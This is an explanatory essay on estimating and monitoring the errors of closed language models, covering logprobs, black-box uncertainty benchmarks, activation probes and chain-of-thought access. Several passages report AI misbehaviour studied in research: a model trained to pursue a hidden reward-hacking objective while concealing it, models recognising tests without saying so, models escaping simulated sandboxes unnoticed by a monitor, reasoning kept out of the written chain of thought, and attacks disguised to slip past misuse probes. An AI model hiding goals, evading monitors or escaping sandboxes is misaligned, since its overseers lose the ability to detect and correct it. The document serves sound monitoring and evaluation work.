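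Adding logprobs to those repeated samples would hardly improve the estimate. If she counts labels, each sample has a variance of 0.598 × 0.402 = 0.240. If she averages each sample's probability of "water", the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.98² = 0.230, which is 4 per cent lower. With a model that doesn't reason first, logprobs would make the repeated samples unnecessary.

This weakens the complaint about OpenAI's withdrawal of logprobs from its reasoning models. But the figures are invented, and some chains of reasoning end without a firm conclusion, in which case a logprob would show real uncertainty about the last step. The probabilities of the reasoning tokens might also show where the model was uncertain, but companies that hide the reasoning are unlikely to return them.

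### What the black-box benchmark found

Wang and Zhang's benchmark, published in June 2026, is the broadest recent test of what an outsider can do with text alone. It compared 24 methods on four models: two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of the datasets had open questions and the fourth was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with 500 questions from each. Methods that relied on repeated samples generally drew five. These are some of the average scores, with the leaders in each category:

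| Method | AUROC, open questions | Calibration error, open questions | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers, asked once | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Deg | 0.78 | 0.14 | – |
| Stated probabilities for several answers, five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
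| DiNCo | 0.82 | 0.13 | – |
| T3 | – | – | 0.86 |
| UF Calibration | – | – | 0.86 |

No method was best in every test. SteerConf asks the same question with prompts that push the model towards more or less confidence, and gives higher confidence to answers that stay the same. It had the highest average AUROC on open-ended questions but did only moderately well on multiple choice. On one dataset, GPT-5-mini followed the cautious prompts so literally that SteerConf's calibration error was 44 points, although the model answered 96 per cent of the questions correctly. DiNCo lowers the confidence in an answer if the model is also confident in rival answers, and combines the result with a measure of agreement between sampled answers.

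The insurer's task most resembles multiple choice, where the best methods used the fixed list of options. T3 has the model argue for each option before it assigns probabilities. UF Calibration measures how firmly the model sticks to an option when one of the alternatives is "all other options are wrong". But T3 can make the answers less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 66 per cent right with it, compared with about 80 per cent when asked just for an answer and a confidence. Asking for probabilities for several answers and averaging over five samples was nearly as good at ranking, and is much simpler to set up.

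The results for GPT-5-mini are the most relevant to a customer of a closed model. It is now an older model, but it is the one for which the deployer on OpenAI's forum could not get logprobs. Averaged over the three sets of open questions, semantic entropy with five samples had an AUROC of 0.72. A single request for probabilities for several answers reached 0.82 at about a fifth of the price, so the deployer could have got a usable score from one well-designed prompt. Taking five samples of the ordinary stated confidence added only about 2 points for this model, compared with 8 to 14 for the other three. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which can make answers with the same meaning look different.

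### How much is lost without internals

A loss of 5 points of AUROC can halve the number of letters the insurer can accept without a clerk. Suppose the scores of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width, and the model is right on 69 per cent of letters. If she allows an error rate of 5 per cent among accepted labels, she can accept about 2 per cent of letters with an AUROC of 0.72, 12 per cent with 0.78 and 25 per cent with 0.83.

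Measuring how much secrecy worsens confidence estimates requires running black-box and white-box methods on the same model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this on open-weight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Averaged over seven measures of quality, the black-box methods Deg and EigV ranked first, ahead of every method that used token probabilities. But results varied by task. For the smallest Qwen3 model, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA and Deg had 0.70, while on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they had 0.64 and 0.55. A black-box method that combines repeated answers with asking the model to check its own work nearly closed the HumanEval gap, with 0.63. Because there are so few problems, the HumanEval figures are each uncertain by about 0.04.

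On school mathematics, the same model had to answer without showing its working and got almost everything wrong. Deg and semantic entropy had AUROCs of about 0.46 and the average token probability had 0.39, all worse than chance. Internal signals could not help much there because the model gave hardly any right answers to identify.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, May 2026) reports results more favourable to white-box methods. It tested 46 scores against hallucinations on four tasks with each of three open-weight models. It defines hallucinations as statements that lack support either in a text the model was given or in what it should have learned in training. Of the seven scores with the highest average AUROC, four used token probabilities and one used attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on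 the others. The other two needed only text. One measured contradiction between sampled answers, and the other was the length of the answer.

The two scores with the best combination of accuracy and consistency both needed token probabilities. One measures how much probability, among the most likely alternatives to each word, goes to words that would contradict it. The other multiplies the improbability of the whole answer by the disagreement between samples. The probability of the whole answer, which also requires logprobs, did well too and needed only a single answer.

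No score was reliable on every task. Agnimo and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of the 46 scores agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they kept the model but changed the task, the average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13. Changing the model mattered less, with agreement ranging from 0.30 to 0.71 depending on the task. An engineer who picks the top-ranked method from another benchmark may therefore get one of the worst methods for her own letters.

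White-box methods performed worst when the model had to stick to a document, for example in a summary. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages for this task. For the largest model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, answer length predicted hallucinations best, with an AUROC of 0.75. The attention score reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true, which requires only text, reached 0.67. Hallucinations appeared in 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of answers and 85 per cent of the longest fifth. Any customer can measure length, but it was close to useless for choosing between answers of similar length.

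The other studies suggest that samples or a second model can often replace internal signals. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Cui and colleagues' best method using the model's own logits averaged an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the best sampling method and 0.72 for the proxy. With Qwen3-32B, the proxy averaged only about 1 point higher than the model's own logits and was clearly worse on TriviaQA. In Lau and colleagues' tests on one set of image questions, the best confidence score based on a single answer had an AUROC of 0.63. Their own method reached 0.85 with two samples and 0.87 with five, so most of the gain came with the second sample.

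For short factual answers, losing token probabilities probably lowers AUROC by 1 to 5 points, and a few extra samples or a surrogate can usually make up for the loss. The insurer's labels are probably similar, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of method on a task like hers. The loss may be greater for code, and for long texts it varies too much by model and task for a single figure to be useful. Neither extra sampling nor token probabilities can detect errors that the model repeats every time.

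All the white-box figures come from open-weight models, because outsiders can't measure the internals of closed ones. Agnimo and colleagues had to use three fairly old models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, since those were the open-weight ones whose answers human annotators had already marked. A larger model that reasons at length may express uncertainty quite differently, and GPT-5-mini behaved differently from the three other models in Wang and Zhang's tests. A developer could measure how much its customers lose without access to the internals by running white-box and black-box scores on the same questions, and could publish the two AUROCs without revealing any weights, activations or logprobs.

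## What monitors that read internal states add

A model's activations may contain signs of a mistake that don't appear in its output. How much a deployer loses without access to the activations depends on how much a monitor can detect from them that it couldn't detect from the text.

### Training and running a probe

The simplest monitor of this kind is the linear probe, which would turn the activation h from just before the label into a score s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). To find the weights w and the constant b, the insurer's engineer sets y to 1 for each checked letter that the model labelled correctly and to 0 for each one it got wrong. Each letter then gets a penalty:

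penalty = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

The penalty for a score of 0.9 is 0.11 if the label is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. A standard algorithm adjusts w and b in small steps until the average penalty stops falling, leaving the language model unchanged.

If each activation has 5,000 numbers, the probe has 5,001 adjustable values, so it could fit 3,000 letters perfectly by chance. Engineers guard against this by penalising large weights and testing the probe on letters it was not trained on.

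Since the model computes its activations anyway, running the probe adds only about 10,000 additions and multiplications per activation. A second language model with 10 billion parameters would need roughly 20 billion of these operations for every token it read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Even these use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model needs to read the same request.

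### How much of the signal is output confidence

A probe can predict a model's errors well just by picking up the model's confidence, which its token probabilities already show. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much of a probe's signal remains after removing the part that reflects confidence.

The experiments mostly used ordinary text instead of questions with right and wrong answers. At each token, the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a high loss means a bad prediction. The method has four steps:

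1. Run text through the model and record, at each token, the loss, the highest probability the model gave to any next token (its confidence), and the activation from one layer.
2. Fit a simple formula that predicts the loss from the confidence and the overall size of the activation.
3. Train a linear probe to predict, from the activation, whether the loss was higher than the formula predicted.
4. On new text, remove from both the probe's score and the loss whatever confidence and activation size can explain, and measure the correlation between what remains.

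The result of the last step is a partial correlation. With a single control c, and with r for the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, it is

r(s, ℓ | c) = (r_sℓ − r_sc × r_ℓc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_ℓc²))

where s is the probe's score and ℓ the loss. Suppose that the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and that each of them has a correlation of 0.6 with the model's uncertainty. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, so more than half of the apparent signal was uncertainty that the output already showed.

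For the smallest version of GPT-2, an old open-weight model from OpenAI, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, they removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the raw signal, with a range of 44 to 76 per cent. Studies that report only a probe's raw performance can therefore greatly overstate what activations add to token probabilities.

This is less reassuring for a customer who gets no token probabilities, because the confidence part of the signal would also be new to her. A probe could supply it after a single request. Without a probe, she has to approximate it by sampling several answers or using a second model.

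In a stricter test, Carmichael also controlled for the predictions of a small neural network trained to estimate the loss from the model's last layer. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained, so the middle of the model contained some information about bad predictions that the network could not recover from the last layer.

### Models that lose the signal

The part of the signal that confidence doesn't explain varies a lot between models:

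| Model | Layers | Correlation left after the controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 12 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.31 |

Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too weak to distinguish from the results of poorly trained probes. Larger models don't always do worse. All the Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, stayed between 0.21 and 0.28.

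The Pythia models are the most informative because their developers trained them all in nearly the same way and saved copies during training. After about 2 billion tokens, the correlation for Pythia 1.4B was 0.31. By the end of training, at 300 billion tokens, it had fallen to 0.11, although the model had become much better at predicting text. The correlation also fell in the slightly smaller Pythia 1B, but then recovered. Using more complicated probes or probing other layers did not restore the signal in the models that had lost it. Nobody knows why some models keep it, since the Pythia models that lost it have both the same number of layers and the same number of attention heads (the parts that draw on earlier text).

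An outsider can't tell whether a closed model has kept this signal. Good answers aren't evidence of it, because Pythia 1.4B predicts text better than Pythia 1B but has a weaker signal. Knowing the basic design wouldn't be enough either, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differ in the signal despite having the same width and the same number of layers and heads. The developer could measure the correlation and publish it without revealing any activations, but would have to repeat the measurement for each new version. The largest model in Carmichael's study is also far smaller than the strongest commercial models, so the findings may not apply to them.

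### What one error in eight means

Carmichael also tested whether the leftover signal helps to find wrong answers. Three open-weight models answered reading, medical and general-knowledge questions. One monitor flagged the 20 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence, and a probe trained on Wikipedia text flagged the 20 per cent to which it gave the worst scores. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, the probe flagged errors that the confidence monitor missed, and these made up between 10.9 and 13.4 per cent of all errors.

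Random flagging would do nearly as well as the probe. If the confidence monitor catches 35 per cent of the errors, a second monitor that flags a fifth of all answers at random will catch about a fifth of the other 65 per cent, or 13 per cent of all errors. Carmichael calculated that random flagging would catch exactly this share on GPT-2's next-token predictions, compared with 14.9 per cent for the probe. There is no such calculation for the question-answering tasks. On next-token prediction, the probe caught 12.0 per cent even in Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost none of the signal. The probe's advantage on GPT-2 was clearer at a stricter flag rate of 10 per cent, where it caught 10.8 per cent of errors, compared with 8.1 per cent for random flagging.

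The probe also did little better than chance on the models' fluent, confident falsehoods, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. The insurer's model makes a similar error when it labels the letter about the fire brigade's hoses "water" every time, and a general-purpose probe would probably miss it. A probe trained on checked claim letters might do better, because it could learn which kinds of letter the model gets wrong.

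### Adding activations to everything else

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained probes on the task itself and compared them with a much stronger rival. They first built an error detector from everything available without activations, including the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Then they added a probe's score and measured how much the AUROC rose:

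| Task | Model | Without activations | With activations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recalling identifiers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

In the first task, the models named catalogue numbers for software weaknesses and attack techniques, and the detector tried to spot invented ones. For Qwen, a detector using only the number reached an AUROC of 0.98, so activations could improve detection very little. The second task, multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, is closer to the insurer's task.

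A gain of 0.039 in AUROC can matter a great deal in practice. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, with the same accuracy and error limit, the insurer could accept about 10 per cent of letters with an AUROC of 0.769 and about 19 per cent with 0.808, or some 900 more a week.

Reading activations helped more with Llama 3.1 8B than with Qwen2.5 7B, even though Carmichael found almost no leftover signal in the Llama model and a clear one in Qwen. The two studies used different versions of the models and measured different things, and Llama's lower starting point left more room for improvement. A model that lacks a general signal of bad predictions may still contain a useful one for a particular task. An engineer can find out only by training a probe on that task, which only the developer can do for a closed model.

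The insurer can copy half of this method without access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues trained their detector on about 1,750 multiple-choice questions per model, and her clerks check a thousand letters every week. She could train a small classifier to predict errors from the letter's words, the model's label and the agreement between samples. It might learn that the model often mislabels letters that mention hoses.

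Other recent comparisons are less favourable to probes. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict when a model's answers to physics problems depend on misleading shortcuts. A probe had an AUROC of 0.760, and a simple score fitted to the entropy of the output had 0.727. With only 135 groups of problems, a difference that small could be due to chance. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes to detect wrong actions by a model that uses software tools. The training examples included no interference. When the test included instructions meant to override the model's normal ones, three measures based on the model's output all beat the probe. One of them was the agreement between repeated answers, which any customer can compute.

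### Probes in use at Google DeepMind

Probes look better for catching misuse, where the developer can collect many labelled examples and has to screen a huge number of requests. Google DeepMind has deployed probes that detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues developed the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and long inputs caused most of their difficulties.

A prompt has one activation per token, so a probe has to combine many scores into one. The simplest way is to take the mean:

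f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

Suppose an attacker hides a 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of harmless code. If a probe scores each token of the request 8 and each token of the code −1, the mean is about −0.999, and the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score instead would catch the request. But the longer a prompt is, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high by accident, and one probe that used the highest score wrongly flagged 82 per cent of long, innocent prompts. Google DeepMind's preferred probe calculates a weighted average of the scores within each ten-token window, then takes the highest average.

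| Monitor | Overall error | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a simple mean | 6.2% | 1.1% | 99% | 48% |
| Preferred probe | 2.6% | 0.7% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 2.0% | 0.3% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 2.2% | 0.2% | 13% | 34% |

The overall error counts a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would produce 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model. Requests with very low probe scores go through, those with very high scores trigger the safeguard, and the language model checks the rest. Sending about 8 per cent of requests to the language model gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although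 the uncertainty was wide.

The last column shows that these monitors are far from stopping a determined attacker. A language model disguised each attack by rewriting the request as part of a story, and the preferred probe missed 42 per cent of these attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

In this comparison, a model that read only the text was at least as accurate overall as the probe, and the main advantage of using activations was their low cost. That matters to Google, which screens requests from the public, but much less to an insurer with 10,000 letters a week. The insurer could afford to have a second model read every letter, or could apply the same two cut-offs to a black-box score and send only the doubtful letters to the second model.

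### Searching for a hidden objective

Some faults may not show in a model's text at all. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it, in what they called an auditing game. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

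The model's objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to exploit most of these flaws while hiding this. A person who talked to the model might notice chocolate in an omelette recipe but would have no obvious reason to connect it with a goal.

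The game is often a natural example for people who want outside access, but it is weaker evidence for access to activations, because three of the four teams received weights and training data together and the fourth received neither. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier success at this task depended crucially on the training data. An auditor who can search that data for "reward model" finds the invented study almost at once.

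### Translating activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, set out to show that activations could be enough. Unlike a probe, their method, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary words without anyone choosing a property first. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, V, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original:

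error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. The share is 0 if the descriptions are useless and 1 if the rebuilt activations are perfect. It reached between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The formula doesn't require readable descriptions, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, and the descriptions stayed readable.

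Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

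In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model gave 491 as its answer without mentioning the conflict. A text monitor could have spotted the mismatch, but the descriptions also suggested that it arose because the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. A separate method for tracing the model's calculations supported this explanation.

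For outside testers, the most important finding is that a model can show internal signs of recognising a test without mentioning it in writing. The researchers looked for these signs in 16 sets of test conversations by checking the descriptions at 50 random points in each reply. In ten of the sets, more than 5 per cent of conversations showed them. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in anything it wrote, so an assessor who saw only the text would have had no warning. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests.

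The descriptions often include false details about the text the model has just read, such as naming a historical figure who doesn't appear in it. The researchers put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across several tokens. They confirmed that the signs of test recognition became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, but they don't treat the percentages as exact.

The team then repeated the auditing game with AI agents as the auditors. Agents that had the descriptions could find the hidden objective without any training data, while agents with an older tool for reading activations did not do so reliably. The researchers had changed the grading to credit evidence from inside the model, so the results aren't exactly comparable with those of earlier games. But they are the best evidence so far that auditors can use activations to find a hidden goal without training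 data.

An outsider could not have done this with activations alone, because the published method starts from two copies of the model's weights. It also takes far too much computation for routine monitoring. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 500-token letter would take 250,000 tokens. Anthropic has released trained versions for some open-weight models, but only Anthropic can use the method on Claude.

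### The hidden chain of thought

The raw chain of thought is easier to use, since anyone with access can read it. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the reasoning from customers, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its hope of monitoring the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that this monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and it did not want to show users reasoning without such training.

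The last reason has merit. If customers complained about what they read, a company would be under pressure to train the reasoning to look polite, which would make it less useful to a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls this kind of monitoring promising but fragile, and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. But the argument mainly concerns showing the reasoning to the public. A company could send the reasoning to a customer's monitoring program under a contract, without displaying it to anyone. It would still have a competitive reason not to, because chains of thought are valuable to anyone trying to copy the model.

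For the insurer, the reasoning could expose errors that repeated sampling can't. Suppose every time the model reads the letter about the hoses, it reasons that the fire is out and the remaining damage is from water. A second model given the insurer's rules could detect that this reasoning ignores the rule on firefighting damage and send the letter to a clerk. A summary of the reasoning might leave out the step that contains the error.

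Simple statistics about the reasoning can also be useful. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) predicted whether a model's final answer was right from eleven features of its reasoning text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. This method performed best among those in the study that didn't use activations. According to the study, however, a probe can score well just by detecting the length of the reasoning or the difficulty of the problem. If the vendor reports the number of reasoning tokens, the insurer could test whether unusually long reasoning predicts wrong labels.

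Monitors matter more when a model acts on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A monitor that sees only actions can therefore miss a lot, but these figures don't show how much seeing the reasoning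 would have helped.

### Reasoning that reveals less

The chain of thought may be losing its value for monitoring, even with full access. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

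One reason to read internal states is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The earlier models that AISI tested could do this only for problems that take up to about 6 minutes. Sorting a claim letter takes a clerk much less time than that, so a model of this kind could choose a label without writing the steps that led to it.

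Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and its report has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links how developers build models to how easily their reasoning can be monitored. Models that predict text better before further training are also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that larger and more intelligent models will be harder to monitor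 through their reasoning.

If that is right, customers will lose less when the chain of thought is hidden, because there will be less in it to read. Monitors would then have to rely more on actions and activations. Customers can see the actions of an agent they run themselves, but only the developer has the activations, so the developer's advantage over outside monitors could grow.

### Live probing of open-weight models

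Until recently, even people who ran their own models had trouble using probes on live traffic. Programs that serve many users process pieces of different requests together, and standard research tools could not track which activation belonged to which request. Two free tools released in 2026 address this. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents one that copies activations out of a running model. It slowed the processing of stored requests by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent and live service by about 6 per cent.

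*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents the other tool, which also runs the probes. An engineer can have a probe check each token and stop the answer if the score is too high, or run it in the background without delaying the answer. The engineer also chooses what happens if the probe doesn't respond in time, so a safety check can stop the answer while a quality check lets it continue. With vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, at least one more token usually appears before the answer stops.

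Both tools attach code to the model as it runs, so they don't work with a model the customer reaches through an API. Khatri notes that text-based monitors work with any model but can use only the text.

An insurer who wants probes today therefore has to run an open-weight model, which may be less accurate than the best closed one. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, if an open model is right on 69 per cent of letters and a probe raises the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808, she could accept about 19 per cent of letters at an error rate of 5 per cent. A closed model with no probe and an AUROC of 0.769 would need to be right on 76 per cent of letters for her to accept as many at the same error rate.

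## Technical ways to share internal signals without handing over the model

A developer can share information derived from a model's internal states without publishing the states themselves. It can return coarser numbers, run a customer's probe on its own machines, let approved code run beside the model, or prove a statement about the model without revealing the model. These options differ most in whom the outsider has to trust.

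| Option | What the outsider gets | Whom she has to trust | Use with leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded logprobs for the top few tokens | A few numbers per token | Nobody, since she can test them on checked labels | Some older models return exact ones |
| Hosted probe | A score or flag per answer | The developer, with her letters | Developers' own monitoring only |
| Remote research environment | Results of approved code | The developer, to run it on the right model | Small projects |
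| Secure enclave | Results of a private test | The chip maker and the cloud company | A pilot on a light Gemini model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a fixed model gave an answer | The proof software and its cryptography | Prototypes on open-weight models |

### Coarser logprobs and published curves

The simplest option is to return logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, rounded to one decimal place. For the flooded kitchen, the insurer would get −0.2 for "water" instead of −0.24, which changes the probability from 0.79 to 0.82. Recalibration would correct most errors of that size. Rounding loses more information about the most confident labels, which the insurer hopes to accept, because every probability above about 0.95 has a logprob that rounds to zero. The second most likely token's logprob can still distinguish these labels. If "fire" has all the remaining probability,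 its rounded logprob is −4.6 when "water" has 0.99 and −3.2 when "water" has 0.96.

Unlike complete outputs, five logprobs per response don't reveal the model's width. Each response supplies at most five linear equations about an activation with thousands of unknown entries. For any width of 5 or more, some final weight matrix and set of activations would satisfy all the equations, so they can't determine the true width. This holds only while the logit-bias setting is disabled. Someone copying the model would still learn which answers ranked second and third, which helps somewhat with distillation.

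A developer could also return a calibrated score and publish a reliability curve, which plots observed accuracy against stated confidence. If the developer published a curve for each model version, with the number of test cases behind each point, the insurer could see how often outputs scored 0.93 were correct in the developer's tests. The curve discloses nothing about the model's internals and takes little work beyond the testing. The insurer would still have to check it against its own clerks' labels, for the same reason that hospitals needed to check Epic's figures.

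### How a hosted probe leaks

With a hosted probe, the insurer would upload a few thousand checked letters, and the developer would fit the weights w and the constant b and keep both. For each new letter she would receive only the score s. Undoing the logistic function turns that score back into a linear reading of the activation:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = w·h + b

One reading is one equation in the d unknown numbers that make up h. Suppose she has d different probes reading the same activation. Put their weights in the rows of a matrix A, their constants in a vector c and their readings in a vector y. Then

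y = A h + c, so h = A⁻¹(y − c),

provided that no probe's weights are a weighted sum of the others'. With d = 2, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and constants of zero might give readings of 4 and 2. Adding the two and halving gives 3 for the first entry of h, and subtracting and halving gives 1 for the second. A model with a width of 5,000 needs 5,000 such readings.

Keeping the probes' weights secret doesn't help much. Without A the customer can't compute h, but she has A h, which contains the same information in different coordinates. She could train any further linear probe on her readings without the developer's help. If she ordered more than d probes, the rank of her table of readings would stop growing at d and reveal the width, as it does with logits.

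She also wouldn't need 5,000 real tasks, because she could upload the same letters repeatedly with random labels and get a different probe each time. Since the entries of an activation tend to vary together, a few hundred readings might capture most of what is useful.

The developer therefore has to limit the number of probes that read any one activation, including probes ordered through other accounts. Limiting the number of letters would not help, since one probe run on a million letters gives only one number about each. With ten probes and a width of 5,000, h could still vary in 4,990 independent directions without changing any reading.

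Returning a flag instead of a score cuts the leak to one bit per reading, but only if the developer fixes the cut-off. A customer who can change the cut-off can halve the possible range of the score with each request and know the score to within a thousandth after ten. A fixed cut-off is also less useful to the insurer, who may want to accept more letters in a busy week. A score with only 20 possible values is a reasonable compromise, because it leaks at most 4.3 bits per reading and still lets the insurer choose a cut-off.

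Hosting is cheap, and Google DeepMind's misuse probes show that it works on a commercial model. However, the insurer has to trust the developer with her policyholders' letters.

### Proposals from March 2025

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, proposed ways for assessors to examine general-purpose models remotely without being able to steal them. One level of access, "de facto white-box", lets an assessor run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters. They preferred assessments at the developer's premises but thought legal and geopolitical obstacles made these unfeasible for the time being.

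They sorted the threats by the attacker's resources, from hobby hackers to state campaigns, and by how much deliberate intent each threat requires. An assessor who leaves a password in an unsecured folder needs no malice at all, while a foreign intelligence service that breaks in through an unknown software flaw needs a great deal. Their safeguards cover five aspects of an evaluation:

- keeping the inputs secret, including the weights and the test data
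- making sure that nobody can work the secrets out from the results
- confirming that the model under test is the right one
- confirming that nobody has altered the results
- controlling who may run what, and keeping a record of it

Tlaie and Farrell judged homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, to be far from ready for large language models. They considered secure enclaves the most promising way to protect inputs, but were unsure whether enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs could handle models with billions of parameters. Later work has at least partly resolved their doubts about both.

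### Sending the code to the model

In a remote research environment, an outsider writes a program, and the company reviews it, runs it on its own machines and returns only the result. The non-profit OpenMined makes software for this called PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that OpenMined has deployed its infrastructure with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project with the research group EleutherAI to show that outsiders can run their own safety tests on private training data without seeing it.

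An insurer could use such an environment to find out whether a hosted probe is worth having. Her program would train a probe on half of her checked letters and test it on the other half. The company would reveal only the probe's AUROC, which she could compare with that of her black-box score.

The program's output could leak information the company wants to keep secret. A trained probe is a list of d weights, so its length reveals the model's width, and a dishonest researcher could hide activations in the digits of an innocent-looking table. Someone at the company therefore has to read each program, which is slow and takes up staff time. Tlaie and Farrell suggest adding statistical noise to the results as further protection. The researcher has to trust that the company ran the program on the model it sells.

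### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that protects a computation from everyone else on the machine, including the machine's operator. It lets two parties who don't trust each other run a test together:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the assessor encrypts the test questions.
2. The enclave loads a program that both have approved. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this program and signs it with a built-in key.
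3. Each party checks the signature and only then releases its decryption key to the enclave.
4. The program runs the test and sends out only the results that the parties agreed on.

The assessor needs this protection too, since a developer that had seen her questions could train the model on them.

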